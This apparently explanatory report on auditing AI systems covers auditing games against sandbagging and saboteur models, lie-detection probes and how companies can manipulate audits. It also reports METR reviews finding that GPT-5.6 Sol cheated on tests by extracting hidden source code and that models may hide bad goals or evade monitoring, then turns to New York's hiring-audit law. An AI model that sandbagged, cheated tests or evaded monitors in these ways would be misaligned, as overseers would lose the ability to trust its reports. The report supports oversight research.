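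Fine-tuning worked best. When the auditors trained a sandbagging model on a correct answer to one of the test questions, it reliably regained its full ability. This supports Casper and colleagues on the value of fine-tuning. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging.

Auditors do better when a model does not conceal its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company openly, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging evidence that audits can detect crude faults, but the test covered only five models and the company was evaluating its own process.

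All of these games rely on faults that researchers planted, and the way they plant a fault affects how easy it is to find. For example, *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, among models with a planted gender bias on clinical questions, a white-box tool revealed less of the bias in those that had kept more of their original chat quality. Planting a fault through narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted faults help as much with naturally occurring ones.

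### Trading access for queries and computing power

Auditing games usually compare a few fixed packages of access. Goyal and colleagues asked whether more queries or a more powerful analysis could make up for a company's refusal to show its model's internals, and how much more would be needed.

Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that they train to do one audit task. They train the probe on examples with known answers and test it on new ones, then repeat this for every combination of three resources:

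- access, which starts with the model's output alone, then adds its raw scores or word probabilities, then its hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output) one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output
- data, meaning the number of queries and responses the probe can use
- computing power, which they measure by the number of parameters in the probe

Combinations of access depth and query count that give the same audit performance lie on a level curve, like points at the same height on a map. If a curve joins deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, the auditor can trade one for the other. This isn't possible if no number of extra queries can match the performance that deep access gives.

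| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the company report the model's response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
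| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimated gap $\hat{\Delta}_i$ and the true gap $\Delta_i$ over $N$ test cases:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat{\Delta}_i-\Delta_i\right|$$

An estimate of 0.13 for a true gap of 0.10 has an error of 0.03, so lower is better.

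AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe separates two kinds of case. For a probe that detects lies, it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC measures how often the probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, not the share of replies it classifies correctly, and it takes no account of how rare lies are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 100 is a lie, then among 10,000 replies it will flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies. An auditor could use those flags to decide which replies to read next, but not to accuse a company of wrongdoing.

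### Fairness gaps: more queries beat more access

Deeper access reduced the error for fairness gaps by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters.

The statistics of sampling explain most of this. Take an auditor who puts $n$ queries to a classifier, half from each group, and compares the shares that get a positive prediction. If the true shares are $p_0$ and $p_1$, the standard error of the estimated gap is

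$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n/2}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n/2}}\;\leq\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The upper limit is 0.5 with 4 queries, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having seen too few of them.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with real records in *Access Denied*. One of their models predicted reoffending among about 25,800 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. Auditors who received only a table of right and wrong predictions for each group could usually estimate the racial gap well, even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such tables in 2021 to examine a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

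A small sample of individual records can mislead an auditor. In a case where the model disadvantaged Black parolees by 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of samples of 500, pointed to a bias against White parolees instead. Removing one important field from the records before the auditor ran them through the model could also distort the result. A company could therefore appear cooperative by handing over a small or stripped-down set of individual records, yet leave the auditor worse informed than a table of totals would.

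The drawback of totals is that the auditor has to trust whoever added them up.

### Falsified answers: outputs alone are useless

The second task tested what happens when the auditor can't trust the company's answers. For each query, a dishonest company ran its model on a different input and reported the result as the answer to the real query. To make the substitution hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose the input closest to the real query that produced the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

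A probe given only a model's predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of what the model was actually given. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the probe had access to internals.

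Together, those gains bring the average only to about 0.7, which is far from reliable. The figures also depend on how sophisticated the cheating is. In another version, the company simply substituted the nearest input that had the opposite prediction. Such inputs tend to lie close to the model's boundary between yes and no, so their raw scores were unusually close to zero, which revealed the cheating almost every time.

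The experiment applies to audits in which the company runs the model and passes on the results. An auditor with the weights wouldn't need the probe, since they could run the query themselves and compare the answers. A company that also falsified the activations would be harder to catch, though Goyal and colleagues expect falsifying activations to be more difficult than changing a single answer.

### Lies: one hidden layer helps, until the lies change

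For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which language models had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes with instructions to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Without any hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave only 0.90 when the probe had the model's word probabilities, which many black-box auditors don't get, and 0.86 when it had the text alone. The size of the probe hardly mattered.

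Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the largest amount of data, text alone gave 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's model was also the only one where extra transcripts could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on other kinds of lies. In one set, a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question after the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it picked a wrong option under similar pressure, and in a third, it gave the opposite of its usual self-description. With full access and the most data, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the wrong-option lies, the probes were close to guessing for two of the three models.

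More training data made this slightly worse on average for the probes that could see hidden layers, and deeper access sometimes made it worse for wrong options. A plausible reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the after-effects of an instruction to lie, which are missing when a model lies for some other reason. This is a serious problem for safety audits because auditors usually don't know what form deception will take in a new model, and a score of 0.99 on a standard lie-detection test would be little evidence that a probe could detect it.

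### What simulated auditors leave out

The small classifiers in the first two tasks take five numbers as input and have three hidden layers. Researchers can train thousands of them and know the right answer for each, which makes the experiment possible. An auditor of a real hiring tool has only one system and doesn't know the right answer. The conclusion about fairness gaps should still apply, because it follows from how sampling works. There is less reason to expect the second task's pattern across hidden layers to hold for large models.

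The probes also do only part of an auditor's job. They analyse queries that someone else chose, whereas the agent in AuditBench found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers by following up a clue. "Computing power" here means the size of a small network, so the results can't show what an auditor would gain from running a team of AI agents for a week. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might get more out of the same access.

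Most importantly, the experiments go no further than activations. They don't test fine-tuning or direct access to weights, training data or internal documents, which are the subject of some of Casper and colleagues' strongest arguments. The finding that deeper layers added little to lie detection is therefore not evidence that auditors can do without these other kinds of access.

### Bargaining over access

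Even with those limits, the experiments can help auditors and companies negotiate over specific kinds of access rather than "full access". In a bias audit, a company that won't give access to its model's internals can offer a large number of queries or complete records instead, and the auditor loses little. To detect a known kind of lie, an auditor may need only the last hidden layer, which a company could supply through an interface without handing over the weights. When the auditor suspects that the company is falsifying answers, extra outputs can't replace seeing inside the model or running it independently.

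AuditBench suggests that auditors also ask to remove the chat format and write the start of the model's reply, which is easy for a company to allow. The sandbagging game suggests asking to fine-tune the model. A company can allow both without releasing the weights.

A company could misuse the finding on fairness gaps to justify refusing access for a safety audit. Auditors could make the opposite mistake by insisting on white-box access for a bias audit when a larger sample would serve them better. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules on auditing specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

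However, the rate of exchange is hard to know in advance. It differed a lot even among the four language models, and measuring it requires full access to the model and a set of cases with known answers. For a closed model, the company could measure it before negotiations start, but an outside auditor could not.

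## Which claims an audit can check

An auditor who sees enough of a hiring tool's outputs can tell whether it recommends men and women at similar rates. But to check a company's claim that it never trained a model on the test questions, an auditor has to look at the training records, because a high score looks much the same whether or not the claim is true. Most claims that auditors check fall into five categories.

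| Claim | Internal auditor | External auditor |
|---|---|---|
| A statistic about outputs, such as an impact ratio | Can calculate it from full records. Trusts that the records are complete. | Can recalculate it from the company's records or estimate it with queries. Trusts that the records are genuine, or that the answers come from the system in use. |
| The absence of a rare failure | Can put an upper limit on the failure rate, and can sample real use after release. Trusts that future use will be similar. | Can put an upper limit on the rate, usually from fewer tests. Also trusts that the tested version is the released one. |
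| How the company trained a model | Can read the code, data and training logs. Trusts that colleagues logged every training run. | Can check whatever logs and data the company supplies. Trusts that it left out nothing important. |
| How the company uses a model internally | Can check permissions, logs and monitoring. Trusts that the monitoring catches what matters. | Can check very little without logs and interviews. Trusts that the company has disclosed all its systems. |
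| Whether the company followed its safety policy | Can compare decisions with the policy. Trusts that the paperwork matches what people did. | Can repeat a sample of the company's tests and interview staff. Trusts that the sample is typical and the staff are candid. |

### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose a chatbot fails on a share $p$ of the requests it receives, and an auditor tests it on $n$ requests drawn at random from real use. The probability that it passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

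$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the system's failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. At 100 million requests a day, that would be 100,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 300 million tests without a failure, which is three days of traffic.

The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every failure. If an automatic grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The tests must also be a random sample of real use, but safety auditors write many of their own tests and aim them at likely weak points. A clean result on hard tests is probably stronger evidence than the formula implies, but it's difficult to say how much stronger. The formula also doesn't cover attackers, who search for one request that works and then repeat it.

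### When the company knows the test

This arithmetic also does not account for a company that knows which cases the auditor will examine and is trying to pass. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching ads. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam ads it found. Scam ads that those searches missed could stay up.

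How far such behaviour could go depends on what the company controls. Researchers have worked this out mostly for a classifier that answers yes or no and an auditor who measures the gap between two groups' rates of "yes".

The audited company may control the explanation of its model. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the word for giving an unfair model a fairer-looking explanation. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such an explanation can also rationalise later decisions it wasn't built to explain, and can transfer to other models. These results are experimental and apply when the auditor judges a model by the explanation the company supplies.

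The company being audited may control the sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) showed that if the auditor can't see the full dataset, a company could pick a sample that looks representative and meets a fairness standard even though the full dataset fails it. Larger samples were the most effective defence.

The company being audited may control the answers the auditor receives. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with no other source of information can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold if the company knows the queries and the measure. The experiment by Goyal and colleagues on falsified answers gave a similar result when the auditor saw only predictions.

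A company may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues prove that it must change at least $(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$ answers, where $d$ is the true gap between the groups, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the auditor allows and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the test. With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a company could hide an excess of one percentage point by changing two answers. The auditor can include check questions whose true answers it knows from another source, such as the public version of the product. But if the company changes two answers in 400, twenty check questions that it can't recognise have about a 10% chance of exposing it. If it had to change 40, the chance would be 88%.

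Godinot and colleagues therefore propose that the company answer a much larger set of questions without learning which answers the auditor will read. The company would then have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. They assume that a regulator can impose this procedure.

### Changing the model after the audit

A company could also answer honestly and then switch models. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) calls an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate whichever model the company switches to. The paper assumes the company must keep giving the same answers to the audited questions, since the auditor could ask them again. It also assumes the auditor knows the type of model, such as a linear classifier, and which group each person belongs to.

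Random sampling can give an accurate estimate and still fail this test. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the auditor sees half the members of a group and estimates the gap well, but the company can then change its decisions about the other half and move the gap by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang found an optimal way to choose queries, but it takes too much computation to use. They also found a more practical method that needs somewhat more queries.

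Knowing the type of model helps only if that type is limited in what it can do. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers on a finite population. If the auditor has tested shares $f_0$ and $f_1$ of the two groups, the gaps that remain possible span a range of

$$2 - (f_0 + f_1)$$

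The gap can run from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Testing 10% of each group narrows that range only to 1.8. The formula doesn't depend on which people the auditor picks, so no way of choosing them can beat random sampling. In experiments on the two larger of three datasets, simple models left a company much less room to vary the gap, while flexible models left almost the full range on one of the two.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated the damage for an audit of fixed size. Let $N$ be the number of people whose results the company could reverse to widen the gap, $B$ the number of people the auditor can check and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. Even against the best possible choice of people to check, the company can widen the gap by at least

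$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

or not at all if $B$ exceeds $N$. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a tool that recommends 500 from one and 400 from the other. The company could widen the gap by recommending the 500 it had rejected from the favoured group and rejecting the 400 it had recommended from the other, so $N$ is 900. If the auditor checks 300 of those 900, the gap can still grow by 0.6, from 10 to 70 percentage points. An auditor who picked 300 people at random would check only about 135 of the 900 on average, so the gap could grow even more.

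This bound also assumes the company can deploy any model consistent with its audited answers. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary models on real datasets, the gap grew less than the theory allows. A real company would have other reasons not to widen the gap that far, since a hiring tool that recommended nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other would be useless to employers, and the disparity would be obvious in its records.

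The theorems describe a single audit of a fixed population. They are a good reason not to treat one set of queries as a lasting certificate, but they don't show that bias audits are futile. An auditor who returns unannounced with new questions, or who has complete records of the tool's real decisions, is in a much stronger position. An internal auditor can also check directly which model the company is running.

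### Training, internal use and safety policies

An auditor has to rely on records and interviews to check claims about what people at a company did. For training, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its computing power and compares that with what it has disclosed. A large amount of unexplained computing could point to a hidden training run. This accounting is technically difficult, and they expect auditors doing shallower audits to trust the company's figures.

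An auditor can instead ask the company for written assurances, which is simpler. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions. METR also asked how much training might have affected the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR couldn't publish the checklist answers, so readers had to trust both Anthropic's statements and METR's judgement of them.

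An auditor checking a company's internal use of AI risks examining the wrong system. A company's main product may be well controlled while a research model that only staff can use has wider permissions and fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake portfolio blindness. External checks of internal use are possible if companies cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

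Compliance with a safety policy is easier to check, because release decisions leave a record of test results, checklists and minutes. An auditor can repeat some of the tests and ask staff whether they followed the policy's steps.

### Checking a claim of "very low" risk

Companies also publish broad claims that rest on several of these narrower ones. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was "very low". Such automation could be dangerous in fields such as weapons development or AI itself, but Anthropic believed the model was not close to being capable of it.

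Tests gave this claim little support by then. On one set of AI research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 at which Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out that the model was as capable as an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with better tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

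METR examined the claim in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of the follow-up with staff, an internal review of the report and some results from internal monitoring. METR found several problems with the survey:

- Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Three thought it likely that the model would meet the threshold, and two thought it already could.
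- Anthropic then contacted those five. Four changed their answers, but the fifth never answered the question directly, and METR objected that the report had counted this missing answer as a "no".
- The lowest probability on the form was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's title and wording could have nudged staff towards lower estimates. One heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

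METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone.

It was still unclear whether ruling out full automation was enough, since a model could greatly speed up AI research while people still chose the research's direction. METR also couldn't tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on staff, because it received only summaries. Anthropic's argument assumed that AI research would be automated before biology or cybersecurity, but METR lacked the expertise to investigate this.

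An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), assessed the risk that Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about one supporting claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR knew of misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic also hadn't specified how often the model could misbehave before this counted as evidence of dangerous goals, so nobody can work out how many tests without misbehaviour would be enough.

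METR learned some relevant facts only in private. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, for example, but told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had done a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on covert sabotage had flaws that had probably made the model look more capable than it was. The disclosure slightly reduced METR's concern about that result, but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other results.

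Anthropic could have vetoed either review but did not. Its publication checks led to only one change, the rewording of a minor point in the March review. The reviews are good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses in a company's argument by reading its documents and asking it questions. But most of the private evidence was Anthropic's own account, so METR would have had trouble detecting a determined attempt to deceive it.

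### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Direct testing doesn't always produce a usable number. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

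| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheats removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

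METR nonetheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so an important conclusion of an external evaluation depended partly on the company's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve the published account. METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

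Another source of doubt would have remained even with more testing before release. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, and METR took this as a sign that worse behaviour would also come to light. If monitoring caught much less misbehaviour in a later model, training might have fixed the problem or taught the model to avoid detection. METR thinks an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell which.

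### Grading how much an auditor took on trust

A three-week test and a year-long audit inside a company can both end in a report of no serious problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to help readers tell such reports apart. They also estimate costs, but these estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
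|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, some documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
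| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

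In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4, intended for uses such as verifying international agreements, in late 2027. By that timetable, only the first two levels are feasible today. The shortage of qualified auditors could cause further delay. Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AI companies often lure these auditors away.

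One objection to the lowest grade, level 1, is that it may make a weak check seem too authoritative. Brundage and colleagues concede that level 1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. A company could still advertise that it had passed an audit, and many customers wouldn't know that the auditor had taken most of its statements at face value. Level 1 findings also go out of date quickly, because a company can change a filter or give a model a new tool soon after the auditor leaves. A grade therefore needs a date and a description of the exact system the auditor examined.

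The levels are also untested. Nobody has shown that auditors at level 3 find more faults than auditors at level 2, and in the auditing games, deeper access sometimes made no difference or made the results worse. The levels mainly describe an auditor's access, time and methods, which may not be what limits the audit. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR could read the model's raw chain of thought and test a version without safeguards, but still had no reliable estimate of the model's time horizon.

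A single grade for a whole audit can understate or overstate how well the audit supports a particular claim. Level 1 access might be enough to settle a claim about average outputs, while a level 3 audit might be unable to rule out a failure that occurs once in 100 million requests. Grading each claim separately and listing what the auditor took on trust would be more informative. METR already does much of this in its reviews, separately rating the information behind each major claim, the quality of the reasoning and its own agreement.

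## Bias audits under New York City's hiring law

Statistics about a system's outputs are among the easiest claims for an auditor to check, and New York City has based a hiring law on them. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has examined the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The law took effect in January 2023, but the city didn't begin enforcing it until July 5, after two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules.

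### Which tools count

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. It applies only when that output is used to "substantially assist or replace" the employer's judgement. Spreadsheets and junk email filters are exempt.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed the second condition. Under the department's rules, a tool counts only if the employer does one of the following with its output:

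- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion from other evidence, including a person's judgement.

Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool as well as on what the tool does. Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring résumés. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision and the interview and references 30% each. The second weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one, and someone applying to both couldn't tell which employer required an audit.

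The law's protection is also limited to people who have applied for a particular position or are up for promotion, according to the department's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer can therefore use an unaudited tool to search a bank of résumés and decide whom to invite to apply.

Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. They don't have to register their tools with the city, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's decision that its tool is exempt. Vendors have no duty to have their tools audited, even though most employers lease the tools and know much less about them than the vendors do. Wright and colleagues point out that a city can regulate employers in its territory but has little power over software companies elsewhere.

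### What employers must do

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor during the audit. The employer or vendor can still choose and hire the auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

At a minimum, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. Cen and Alur observe that the rules don't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

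The employer then posts a summary on the careers section of its website. The summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each group, the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know, and the date the employer started using the tool. It must stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool. The city has no central collection of these summaries.

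Under Local Law 144, employers must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that a tool will assess them and which qualifications or characteristics it will consider. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

Breaking the law costs up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a new violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for 365 days. The total could be higher if each applicant or job posting counted as a separate violation, which the law leaves unclear.

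None of these penalties depends on the audit's results, because the law sets no minimum ratio. In one invented example from the department's rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives 75% of Hispanic men a score above the median but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would let an employer publish that ratio and keep using the tool unchanged. Federal, state and city discrimination laws would still apply, but a different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's discrimination law.

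### Calculating the ratio

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The impact ratio for women is

$$r = \frac{45/150}{80/200} = \frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75$$

This is below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. The selection rate for both groups together is 125 in 350, or 0.357, so the test for statistical significance gives

$$z = \frac{0.40-0.30}{\sqrt{0.357 \times 0.643 \times \left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{150}\right)}} \approx 1.93$$

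This is just below the threshold of 1.96. If the tool selected men and women at the same rate, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 5.3% of the time. With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, $z$ would be about 2.73, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

The employer in this example and a critic could fairly disagree over the tool, because it falls short of the four-fifths rule but the gap isn't statistically significant. Local Law 144 doesn't require a significance test, but readers can do one themselves because the employer must publish the numbers of applicants and the selection rates.

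When a group is small, a single selection can change its ratio a lot. In another of the department's invented examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they publish the group's numbers and explain the omission. This avoids some false alarms, but the smallest groups may never get a ratio. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

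Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. But employers rarely want exactly half of their applicants. For example, 100 men and 100 women might apply, with 50 of each scoring above the median, and the employer might interview only the top 20. If 16 of those are men, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.25 at the employer's cut-off but 1.0 in the audit.

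### Pooling employers

The rules also allow an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Opposite disparities can then cancel out.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 for women |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.33 for men |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both employers have large, statistically significant gaps, but each could post an audit showing none. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data, however little, or has never used the tool before. The other employers need not have been hiring for similar jobs. This problem has occurred in practice with the pymetrics tool, which passed the four-fifths rule overall but failed it for some jobs.

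Some pooling is justified because a firm that hires twenty people a year couldn't produce a meaningful ratio from its own records. But a large employer could, and the rules don't require it to report its own results next to the pooled ones.

### What the ratio leaves out

Local Law 144 requires bias audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can comply without checking whether the tool rejects older applicants or people with disabilities. This is a serious gap for game-based tools like the one pymetrics sold.

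The ratio also doesn't measure validity, meaning whether the scores predict job performance. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1.0 even though it would be useless. Applicants who read the audit also can't compare the tool with human recruiters, since no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their recruiters.

Another difficulty is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. The department forbids auditors to infer it, so these people drop out of the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much this could matter. If $s$ of the $n$ known members of a group were selected, and $x$ applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate $R$ lies somewhere in the range

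$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\leq\; R \;\leq\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

if all the unknown applicants belong to that group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of them and the upper limit that it selected all of them. Add 50 unknown applicants to the example of 45 women selected out of 150, and the women's rate could be anywhere from 22.5% to 47.5%. With the men's rate still at 40%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.56 or as high as 1.19. It's very unlikely that every missing person belongs to one group, so these are outer limits, but they show how little a ratio of 0.75 can mean when the unknown group is large.

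### 391 employers, 18 audit reports

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for the documents that the law requires. The students checked a random sample of employers, drawn mainly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. After an hour's training, they spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a keen applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports, a nonprofit, emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

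Of 391 employers, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to applicants. Only 11 of the 391 had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audit reports and 12 had posted notices.

The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools, or may have used them in ways the law doesn't cover. Others may have notified applicants by email, or put their audits where the students didn't look. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell whether the rest are in breach, because they don't know which ones the law applies to. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance."

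Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law didn't cover its tool. The sample leans towards professional jobs for graduates, so the rates could differ for warehouses or shops, where employers may well use other tools.

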